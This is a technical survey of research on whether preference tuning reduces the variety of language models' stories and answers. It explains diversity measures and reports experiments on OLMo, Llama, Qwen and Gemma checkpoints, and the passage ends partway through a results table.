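# Do language models write less varied text after preference tuning? The experiments on stories, poems, ideas and open questions

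## Base models, tuned models and how variety is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. The model writes by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities, so repeating the process usually produces different text. Developers train chat assistants in two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. In the second, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, partly using judgements about which of two answers is better.

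People have speculated since at least 2022 that the second phase of training narrows what a model writes. An assistant asked for a story could write a different one each time, but assistants often return variations on a few ideas. Researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse. The answer to whether preference tuning causes it depends on which models one compares and what one counts as a difference.

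### What each stage of training does

A base model continues text. For example, it may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Given a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

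Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that change. It keeps the same next-token training but feeds the model only examples in which a good answer follows a request. Preference tuning works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then generates answers and shifts towards those that score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the quantity that this last step maximises as

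R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, RM the reward model's score, and KL a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. The penalty matters for variety. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. With it, the exact optimum multiplies each answer's SFT probability by exp(RM/β) and rescales. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, two stories that were equally likely after SFT and that differ by 0.1 in reward end up about 7.4 to 1. On paper, then, a slight preference is enough to thin out the alternatives. Real training stops short of the optimum, by an amount that only experiments can establish.

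Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a final stage after preference tuning. RLVR rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. No program can check a poem in that way, so any effect of RLVR on creative writing is presumably a side effect of training on other tasks.

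A released assistant has normally been through several of these stages, and most studies compare it only with its base model, not with any version in between. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, pairs each public Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base model with its official instruction-tuned version. This comparison has the advantage of holding the architecture and pretraining data fixed. But it tests post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT, or the effect of the training method from that of the examples the developers used.

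Tuning methods have also changed. According to Lambert, the 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 SFT examples, then a reward model, then one round of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and a small RLVR run. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and distil them into one, and the leading closed models go through many rounds whose details their developers don't disclose. Two studies comparing base and instruct models three years apart may therefore be measuring the effects of quite different tuning.

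Some studies examine the tuning stages separately. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an early attempt, used a series of models from a controlled tuning run and found that the SFT and reward-based steps affected diversity differently. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF. The best models for this purpose come from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family with a published checkpoint after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to follow one base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

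Even Olmo 3's base model has been trained on some instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues added it, along with worked-out chains of reasoning, late in pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. If such data make a model's writing less varied, some of that loss has already occurred in the base model, and comparing the base and tuned models would understate the total.

### Variety within a prompt, variety across prompts, and novelty

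Researchers can measure variety among answers to the same prompt or among answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues define both formally. They draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and apply some diversity measure D. Per-input diversity is the average of D over the 500 sets of 16. Across-input diversity is D applied once to a set containing one output from each prompt.

A model can have high variety across prompts and low variety within each one, or the reverse. A model that always writes the same story for a given premise has no variety within a prompt but may have a good deal across prompts. Another model might write ten quite different plots for each premise but give the heroine the same name whatever the premise. Low variety within a prompt is a problem for a user who asks for ten ideas, while someone who reads thousands of machine-written stories notices the lack of variety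 across prompts.

Novelty is a separate property, the degree to which output differs from text that already exists. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scores diversity as the average distance among a model's responses, and novelty as the distance from a response to the nearest text in a reference set. Researchers can also measure novelty by searching the output for word sequences that never occur in the training data. Variety and novelty can occur separately, since a model could recite ten different nursery rhymes or write the same original story ten times. How tuning affects variety and how it affects copying therefore need separate evidence.

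### Words, vectors and kinds

Texts can also differ in what they express or only in how they express it. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call these content diversity and form diversity, and illustrate them with replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" share no words but mean the same thing, while "Pretty much everything" means something different.

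The oldest measures compare surface wording. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Ten identical copies of a story score a tenth of what one copy scores. Long texts repeat common phrases, so the score falls with length, which makes it hard to compare models that write at different lengths. Kirk and colleagues use a corrected version that divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected at that length. Neither version distinguishes a paraphrase from a new idea, so the paraphrases "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" score as fully varied.

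Embedding measures are meant to measure variety in content. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs in the set. The score depends on which features of the texts the encoder picks up. It also doesn't show how the texts are grouped. Ten stories in two tight clusters of five, with the clusters at distance 1 from each other, have the same mean distance, 0.56, as ten stories that all lie 0.56 apart.

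The remaining measures sort outputs into kinds, or behave as though they did. To see how these measures relate, suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten stories, and a reader notes where each story is set. The base model's stories have six settings, with 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 stories in each. The tuned model's stories have three, with 8, 1 and 1.

The simplest score is the number of settings, which is 6 for the base model and 3 for the tuned model. This score ignores that eight of the tuned model's ten stories share one setting. Another score is the number of pairs of stories with different settings. Ten stories make 45 pairs. In the base set, the three stories in the most common setting make 3 matching pairs, and the two settings with two stories add 1 pair each, so 5 pairs match and 40 differ. In the tuned set, the eight stories in one setting make 28 matching pairs, so 17 differ.

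Entropy is calculated from the fraction of stories in each setting. If these fractions are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 1.70 for the base set and 0.64 for the tuned set. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret. This is the effective number of settings, meaning the number of equally common settings that would give the same entropy. It is about 5.45 for the base set and about 1.89 for the tuned set, which has three settings in all.

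| | Base model (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) | Tuned model (8, 1, 1) | Ten different settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Pairs that differ | 40 of 45 (0.89) | 17 of 45 (0.38) | 45 of 45 (1.00) |
| Effective number | 5.45 | 1.89 | 10 |

The last column shows a weakness of pairwise averages. From the base set to a set with no repeats, the effective number nearly doubles, but the share of differing pairs rises only from 0.89 to 1. A pairwise score that is sensitive to changes at low variety barely changes at high variety, so a large loss from a very varied starting point can look small.

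Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, make this criticism of average dissimilarity and offer a way to compute an effective number for texts that nobody has sorted. One enters the similarity of every pair of texts into an n-by-n table K, with ones on the diagonal, and divides by n. The eigenvalues of that table are never negative and always sum to one, so they can play the part of the shares:

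Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If similarity is 1 for two stories in the same setting and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the shares of each setting, and the Vendi score is 5.45 for the base set and 1.89 for the tuned set. Embeddings rarely give two stories in the same language a similarity of 0, which changes how the score behaves. Ten stories in ten different settings, with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair, would score about 5.35, which is lower than the base set's score even though the base set repeats settings. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same similarity function and number of samples. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a parameter that controls how much rare items count. The score approaches the number of different settings (6 and 3 here) as the parameter nears zero, and depends only on the most common setting (3.3 and 1.25) when the parameter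 is infinite. The paper recommends low values for measuring diversity and the infinite one for detecting duplicates.

Researchers who want explicit kinds now usually have a language model assign them. Springer and colleagues have a model give each story a one-word label on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. They compute the entropy of the labels on each attribute and average the eight. The result is easy to interpret because one can see, for example, that the locations narrowed and the genres did not. But the method records only the attributes on the list. It also treats all differences between labels as equal, so a village counts as no more similar to a farm than to a space station. And averaging over attributes ignores how they combine. The average entropy is the same whether every forest story is a fairy tale and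 every city story a detective story, which gives two kinds of story, or settings and genres mix freely, which gives four.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count distinct answers instead. They treat two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand on this basis and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the 100 held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. To sort answers into groups, the classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and the answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. The score is the number of groups among ten samples. It ignores the size of the groups, so ten answers split 8, 1, 1 score the same as ten split 4, 3, 3.

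Zhang and colleagues' guidelines treat two stories with the same plot but different character names as the same answer, whereas Springer and colleagues' scheme includes the character's name among eight things that can vary. A model that changed only the names would therefore show no variety under the first definition and some under the second, and both results would be valid.

### How far automatic scores agree with people

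Tevet and Berant ran the standard test of such measures. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, and then to pick one response and rephrase it five times. Every set varied in wording but only half varied in content, so a good measure of content variety should separate the two halves. The prompts were four-sentence stories that needed an ending, Reddit comments, and three-word openings.

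Distinct n-grams did poorly, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33 on the three tasks. Mean pairwise similarity from Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, did better, at 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68. Diversity ratings from other crowdworkers did best, at 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78, though only narrowly on the Reddit replies.

In a companion test, Tevet and Berant varied the text by changing the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more frequent when raised. The n-gram scores tracked temperature better than human judgments did, so they concluded that temperature mostly changes form. This finding is relevant to any claim that a tuned model needs only a higher temperature to write more varied text.

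These were single sentences, and the encoders date from 2019 or earlier. Later work has closed the gap less than one might expect. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) built a measure from the probabilities that a base model assigns to each response when given the others as context. On Tevet and Berant's larger benchmark, the measure sorted at best 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for the Sentence-BERT baseline.

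Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding measures on collections of sentences whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, and how far apart the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did tolerably on simulated data, but on Wikipedia sentences its correlation with the true diversity ranking fell to about 0.5. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 there, and the best measure, an entropy computed on a graph of the embeddings, averaged 0.88. Mean pairwise distance tracked the number of topics and their evenness poorly with one encoder and reasonably well with another. Su and colleagues advise against using it. Their collections held 10,000 sentences each, so the advice may not fully apply to sets of ten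 or a hundred stories. Still, a finding that rests on mean pairwise distance with a single encoder needs support from another measure. Karouzos and colleagues found tasks where n-gram scores rose after tuning while embedding scores fell, so the choice of measure can even change the direction of the result.

### Why the comparison is hard to make fair

A tuned model can be asked for a story, but a base model given the same request may produce a list of further writing exercises or a forum thread about them. Springer and colleagues therefore have the base model continue from "Once upon a time" and instruct the tuned model to write a story that opens with those words. The inputs then differ, which may account for part of the measured gap in variety. Giving both models only the opening words removes this difference, but it takes the tuned model out of the chat format in which people use it, and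 that format may itself affect variety. Sampling settings raise a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which made the comparison controlled but put the base model below the 1.0 that its developers recommend.

Base models also produce incoherent text more often, and incoherent text counts as varied. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that random tokens are maximally diverse. In their programming experiments, a Llama 3.1 base model looked the most varied by embedding distance, but very few of its programs ran. In the worked example, suppose the base model's three one-off settings were a page of links, half a recipe and a string of dates. Without them, seven stories remain, in groups of 3, 2 and 2, and the effective number drops from 5.45 to 2.94. The tuned model's is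 still 1.89, so the gap narrows by about 70%. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) therefore requires that scrambled word order or nonsense words not raise the score of a reliable measure. Shypula and colleagues measure what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts differences only among outputs of adequate quality.

Human raters tend to make the opposite error. Tevet and Berant noticed in pilot experiments that people give a varied set a low diversity score when the writing is bad, so they had to tell their raters to ignore quality. The same thing may have happened in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated sets of five stories. One of the three models compared, which scored 1.8 out of 5 for quality, did relatively worse on diversity with the raters than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests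 that quality may have influenced the raters but does not test this. An automatic score may therefore overstate the diversity of an erratic base model, while raters who aren't told to ignore quality may understate it.

Finally, outsiders cannot compare the most widely used models before and after tuning, because the leading closed assistants have no public base version. Some open models lack one too. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model, was released without its base model. Direct evidence on what tuning does therefore comes from open families such as Llama, Qwen2.5 and OLMo. Extending it to closed models is an inference, though a reasonable one given how similar the broad methods are. Zhang and colleagues tested twenty tuned models, including closed ones, but no base versions, so their counts measure how repetitive an assistant is without identifying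 the stage of training that made it so. Without an earlier model to compare with, even the claim that an assistant is unusually repetitive needs a null comparison, an estimate of how similar the answers would be if variety had not collapsed.

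## Continuing published short stories: four OLMo checkpoints against human authors

A base model may not write a story on request, but it will usually continue one that has already begun. To compare each stage of post-training with human writing, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut published short stories partway through and had a base model and three tuned versions of it write the rest. They compared these continuations with each author's own ending.

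The stories include 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, all published between 1945 and 2019 and under 5,000 words. Another 230 come from Tell Me A Story, a research collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts in workshops with feedback and revision. The last 100 come from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction without review. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations from each model at each cut.

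The models are four checkpoints of OLMo 32B: the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, and the final assistant after RLVR. They share an architecture and pretraining data, but the training stages are less distinct than you might expect from their names. According to Ettinger and colleagues, SFT starts from a model that had already learned to imitate long chains of reasoning. The DPO data contain no human judgements. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. A GPT model judged other pairs. RLVR includes general chat as well as maths and code. Any effect of DPO in this experiment therefore comes from training the model to prefer strong models' answers to weak ones', which reflects people's tastes only indirectly.

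The base model received only the story's opening. The tuned models also received an instruction to finish it in the same tone, style and voice, at about the length of the human ending. Li and colleagues sampled all four checkpoints at a fairly high temperature of 1.2.

### Topic jumps, emotions and style

The first measure is how unevenly a story moves from one subject to another. Li and colleagues converted every sentence to an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A continuation scores higher if it stays on one subject for a while and then jumps to another than if it moves in equal steps. On the *New Yorker* stories, the average score was 0.105 for human authors, 0.096 for the base model and 0.081 for the final model.

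The final model's steps were slightly longer on average than the human ones (1.167 against 1.133), so its score is low because its steps are similar in size, not because it stays on one subject. In one of the paper's examples, a human author goes from a night in a pub to "Election day is finally here" without transition, while the final model keeps the characters in the pub, planning a party. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each continuation 200 times, the human score fell by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. Nearly four fifths of the gap between them therefore comes from sentence order.

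To measure emotional content, Li and colleagues used a classifier to give each sentence one of 28 labels, then grouped the labels into families. One family, conflict, covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. Another covers surprise, curiosity, confusion and realization. The classifier matched GPT-5.5's reference labels on 66% of test sentences, and GPT-5.5 agreed reasonably well with human annotators. Li and colleagues estimate that this error rate shrinks the measured gap between human and model text, so the true gap is probably larger.

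The third measure is how much style varies between stories. An encoder trained to ignore content turns each sentence into a vector, and the average of a continuation's vectors represents its style. The measure is the variance of these averages across stories, scaled so that the human value is 1.

| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
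| Conflict (% of sentences) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity (%) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral (%) | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, from eight sentences per continuation | 1 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Fear and nervousness appear in 10% of sentences in the final model's endings, compared with 8% in the human endings, and sadness appears in 11%, compared with 9%. The emotions the final model lacks are mainly anger and curiosity.

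The style result doesn't depend on the encoder. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain counts, such as comma rate, average word length and the share of function words, and again found less variance across the final model's stories than across those by human authors. The variance was 0.73 times the human level, a smaller reduction than with the encoder.

### Why the base model is not simply more human

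The model's writing differs from the human authors' even before tuning. The base model's average unevenness is close to the human figure, but its continuations vary more widely. The middle 90% of them range from 0.027 to 0.188, compared with 0.063 to 0.162 for human authors and 0.056 to 0.108 for the final model. The base model also writes more than twice as many conflict sentences as the human authors do, and its style varies six times as much.

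Stories can also have a high share of conflict without much emotional variety. Li and colleagues report shares for seven families of emotion. The effective number of families, calculated from these shares, is 6.0 for the human endings, 3.6 for the base model, 5.5 after SFT and 5.2 for the final model. Nearly 80% of the base model's sentences fall into two families. By this measure, tuning made the emotional content of the *New Yorker* continuations more varied. These figures pool all the sentences, so they don't show how emotions vary within or between stories, but they do show that "muted" and "less varied" are separate findings.

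Some of the base model's *New Yorker* text may not be normal fiction. Its continuations average 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The software split the text wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark was followed by a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so sentences this long suggest badly punctuated or broken prose, which is plausible at a temperature of 1.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the excess of conflict reflects the emotional genres common on the web. If so, we would expect an excess in all three collections, but the base model's conflict share is within about a point of the human one on both Tell Me A Story and StoryStar.

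Short continuations also inflate the measured style variance, because an average over a few sentences is noisy. When Li and colleagues estimated every continuation's style from eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6 times the human level to 2.5 times. It fell below the human level when they gave the base model the tuned models' instruction as plain text. On the other two collections, the base model's variance was never above the human level, at 0.75 times for Tell Me A Story and 0.95 for StoryStar. The final model's figures there were 0.52 and 0.33. Style variance shrank in all three collections, but the drop from six times the human level to half of it greatly overstates the reduction.

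### Five continuations of one opening

Comparing one model with hundreds of authors is a little unfair, since any single writer would have a narrower range of style than all the contributors to *The New Yorker* together. Li and colleagues also compared the model's four checkpoints with each other. They measured how much the style varied among the five continuations of each opening, and scaled the results so that the base model's figure was 1. The figure was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 in the final model.

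These are the study's most direct results on variety within a prompt. The drop in variance from base to SFT is hard to interpret, because the prompt format also changes and the base model's continuations are so short. From SFT to DPO, the prompt and sampling settings stay fixed and the lengths are similar, and the variance more than halves. The average distance between pairs of samples falls less over the same step, from 1.14 times the base figure to 0.73 times.

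These numbers describe only style, so the experiment leaves open whether the tuned models also chose from fewer plots. Continuations can be similar in voice without being similar in plot, or the reverse, and none of the study's measures would detect five that all ended with the same reconciliation. Unevenness describes how each continuation moves between subjects, whatever the subjects are, and the emotion shares are averages.

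### Why professional fiction shows the largest gap

The final model writes in much the same way whichever collection the opening comes from. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity is 41% in the human *New Yorker* endings, 27% in Tell Me A Story and 23% in StoryStar. In the final model's versions, it is 21%, 20% and 17%. The largest stylistic distance between two human collections is 0.61 on Li and colleagues' scale, while the largest between two sets of the final model's continuations is 0.01. The gap between human and model writing is therefore widest for *The New Yorker* mainly because its authors write least like the tuned model.

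This loss of variety across prompts occurred despite an instruction to keep each story's style and voice. Li and colleagues present it as a contrast between human authors and the final model, but their results for the intermediate checkpoints show when it arose. The emotional shares of the three collections spanned 18 percentage points for the human endings, 12 after SFT and fewer than 4 after DPO. The spread in unevenness was larger after SFT than among the human authors (0.015 against 0.012), and DPO reduced it to 0.004.

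The difference in unevenness between human authors and the final model is 0.023 for *The New Yorker* and 0.025 for StoryStar, which are statistically indistinguishable, and 0.017 for Tell Me A Story. The claim that the gap is largest for professional fiction therefore holds for emotion and style but not for the movement between topics.

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 open models the first part of a story and compared the probability each model assigned to the author's next sentence with the probability it assigned to its own. The negative log-probability, the usual measure of surprise, was typically two to four times as high for the human sentence. Some gap is inevitable because a model samples its own sentence from the same probabilities used to score it. Sui therefore relies mainly on measures that subtract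 how probable the words would be without the preceding story, and these also showed a gap. This gap was wider for *The New Yorker* than for Tell Me A Story, and wider for tuned models than for their base models.

### Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on matched pairs from three other families: Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They didn't test intermediate checkpoints of these models, so the results cover post-training as a whole.

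Unevenness fell in all nine combinations of model family and collection. The drop was clear for Llama (from 0.084 to 0.068 on *The New Yorker*), but only 0.001 for Gemma on two of the three collections. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity also fell in all nine. On *The New Yorker*, it fell from 68% to 39% for Qwen, from 68% to 35% for Llama and from 55% to 33% for Gemma. Three of the other six drops were under 3 percentage points.

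These tuned models ended up near or above the human level, whereas OLMo ended up far below it. On the *New Yorker* stories, all three finished within about 2 points of the human shares for the matching stories, which were 41, 37 and 33%. On the other two collections, all three finished above the human level, and Llama was still at 56% where human authors were at 23 to 25%. Post-training reduced these emotions in every family, but only OLMo's result looks like emotional flattening relative to human fiction.

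Style was less consistent still. The table gives the variance across stories before and after tuning, as a multiple of the human figure.

| | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me A Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.41 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 1.35 | 0.54 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.47 → 0.09 | 0.67 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.28 |

Variance fell in five cases and rose in four. Gemma's fell by more than half in every case, while Llama's never fell. All three base models also varied less in style than the human authors, which is another reason to treat the OLMo base model's sixfold figure as an oddity.

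### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues raise the objection that tuning may act on an undisciplined base model like a literary editor, who also removes excess emotion, smooths abrupt transitions and makes the style consistent. They give two replies.

An editor would have stopped sooner. The final model's level of emotion falls below the human level, and the paper says the model ends further from human writing than the base model was. The paper's figures support only part of this. Conflict goes from 27 percentage points above the human share to 12 below it, and surprise and curiosity go from 12 above to 8 below. Only the neutral share ends slightly further away, moving from 15.5 points below to 16.4 above. The other three model families did not overshoot to a similar degree.

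Their other reply is that *The New Yorker*'s stories were professionally edited, yet OLMo's style moved away from them as tuning went on. This is more persuasive, and it holds even without the base model, since the distance grew from 0.41 after SFT to 0.52 in the final model. On Tell Me A Story, though, tuning brought the style closer to the human authors, reducing the distance from 0.088 to 0.018. The editing interpretation therefore fits the style data for ordinary fiction fairly well. It explains the convergence between collections less well, because a competent editor doesn't make a *New Yorker* story and an amateur's web story sound alike.

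Li and colleagues make no claim about quality, and they did not ask readers, who might have settled whether the tuned continuations are better or merely duller. The long opening also limits the experiment, because the human author has fixed the characters, setting and tone before a model takes over. Li and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on what would happen if the models wrote freely. That is plausible for the tuned models, which might repeat names and settings if they had to invent them. It is less obvious for the difference between base and tuned models, because the base model's broken text may account for much of that difference.

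### Shorter openings

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) left the models much more to invent. They chose 53 story premises from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, using a dataset that predates widespread machine writing, and kept 50 human stories for each. A model received the premise and the first 20 tokens of one human story, then wrote up to 500 tokens. Repeating this for each human story gave 50 machine-written stories per premise. Some of the measured variety comes from the human authors because the 50 openings differ, but base and tuned models both received these openings.

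Peeperkorn and colleagues compared five matched pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and calculated Vendi scores for each premise, using both word sequences and embeddings. The tuned model scored lower than its base model in every pair, even when both received the same plain-text prompt, so the chat format can't be the whole explanation. Using the chat format generally lowered the scores further.

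The paper also measures how much of the human range the models covered. Recall is the share of human stories that fall close to some machine-written story in embedding space, where close means within the distance from that machine-written story to its third-nearest neighbour. Precision is the reverse, the share of machine-written stories that fall close to a human one. Tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so the tuned models' stories were individually more like human stories but together covered less of what people had written. The base models' higher recall partly answers the worry that they only look varied because they produce nonsense, since nonsense should not lie close to human stories. The answer is only partial because scattered outliers have distant neighbours, so more human stories count as close to them.

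For OLMo and OLMo 2, Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the intermediate checkpoints. Both SFT and DPO reduced variety, and DPO had a much stronger effect on recall. RLVR, used only for OLMo 2, changed little. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the DPO effect to training on human preferences. But according to Ettinger and colleagues, the OLMo 2 preference data relied on a language model as judge, so human preferences were no more directly involved than in the newer OLMo model that Li and colleagues used.

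Peeperkorn and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by combining the tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's in equal parts. This raised the scores within each premise for four of the five models, with no loss of precision. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety. It is also the model whose style variance did not shrink in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

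Both studies found that DPO narrows OLMo's fiction and that the reinforcement learning stage adds little, but their results for SFT are less consistent. In the *New Yorker* continuations, SFT accounts for nearly all of the drop in conflict and about half of the drop in unevenness, while DPO accounts for most of the drop in surprise and curiosity and most of the narrowing among samples from one opening. Part of the apparent SFT effect in these continuations may come from the change of prompt or the base model's odd output. The DPO effect doesn't have that problem, and it appears in three generations of OLMo and at two model sizes. But all of these models come from one developer, so the result may not carry over to other training recipes. Even within Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that the version trained to reason at length lost most of its variety at SFT.

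## "Once upon a time" from small and large models

The continuation experiments gave each model at least a premise and the first words of a human story. Springer and colleagues supplied only "Once upon a time", so the models had to invent everything else. They compared four matched pairs of models from Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and four from Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. A Qwen3 model labelled each story's main character, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, style of worldbuilding and main imagery, and summarized the story in one word.

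In both families, the average entropy of these labels rose with size among the base models and fell with size among the tuned ones. Post-training therefore reduced variety most in the largest models.

Broken text can't explain both trends. Small base models produce the most of it, and nonsense tends to get unusual labels, so if broken text were the cause, these models should have looked the most varied, but they looked the least varied. Among tuned models, though, counting some mistakes as variety would exaggerate the trend, because a small assistant makes more mistakes than a large one.

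The rise among base models has less support elsewhere. Shypula and colleagues had a language model judge how similar pairs of stories were, and found that larger Llama base models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Larger size also doesn't restore the variety of the training text by itself. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that even models with about 7 billion parameters wrote continuations that covered a narrower range than the training text.

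Springer and colleagues also tried prompting the tuned models in two other ways. In one, the model brainstormed ideas and then wrote a story from them. In the other, it wrote 2, 8 or 32 stories in a row, with an instruction to make them different. With both methods, the tuned models' stories were still less varied than the base models'. Variety also still fell with model size, except when Llama models wrote several stories in a row, where it stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest.

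Small models can also lose a lot of variety. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared a base model and a tuned model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 120 open-ended prompts. The base model's answers had a median concentration score of 0.38, compared with 0.97 for the tuned model's.

### Ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts

Zhang and colleagues had reported the decline among tuned models a year earlier, using a much wider range of requests. They wrote 100 prompts covering random choices (roll a 20-sided die), facts with many right answers (name a capital city in Africa), creative writing (tell a riddle) and opinions (the best car to buy in 2023). They took another 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the requests that allowed many good answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85%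 of the 100 prompts the team checked.

Each of twenty tuned models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The team's classifier counted the distinct answers in each set of ten.

To compare the models with people, eight members of the team answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered each prompt eight times. The people's answers were more varied. The eight people named eight different cars when asked for the best car of 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers the paper prints. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, the people gave seven names and GPT-4o gave two.

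All eight people worked or studied at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues regard the variety in the group's answers as roughly a lower bound for people in general. But they compared the group with a single model, and they acknowledge that one person asked about cars again and again would probably repeat the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability p = 0.8, and that a repeat is worth nothing:

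utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ.

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is a reward model's estimate of the answer's quality, from 1 to 10. Ten different, perfect answers score 10, while one perfect answer repeated ten times scores about 2.2.

| Tuned model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
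| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

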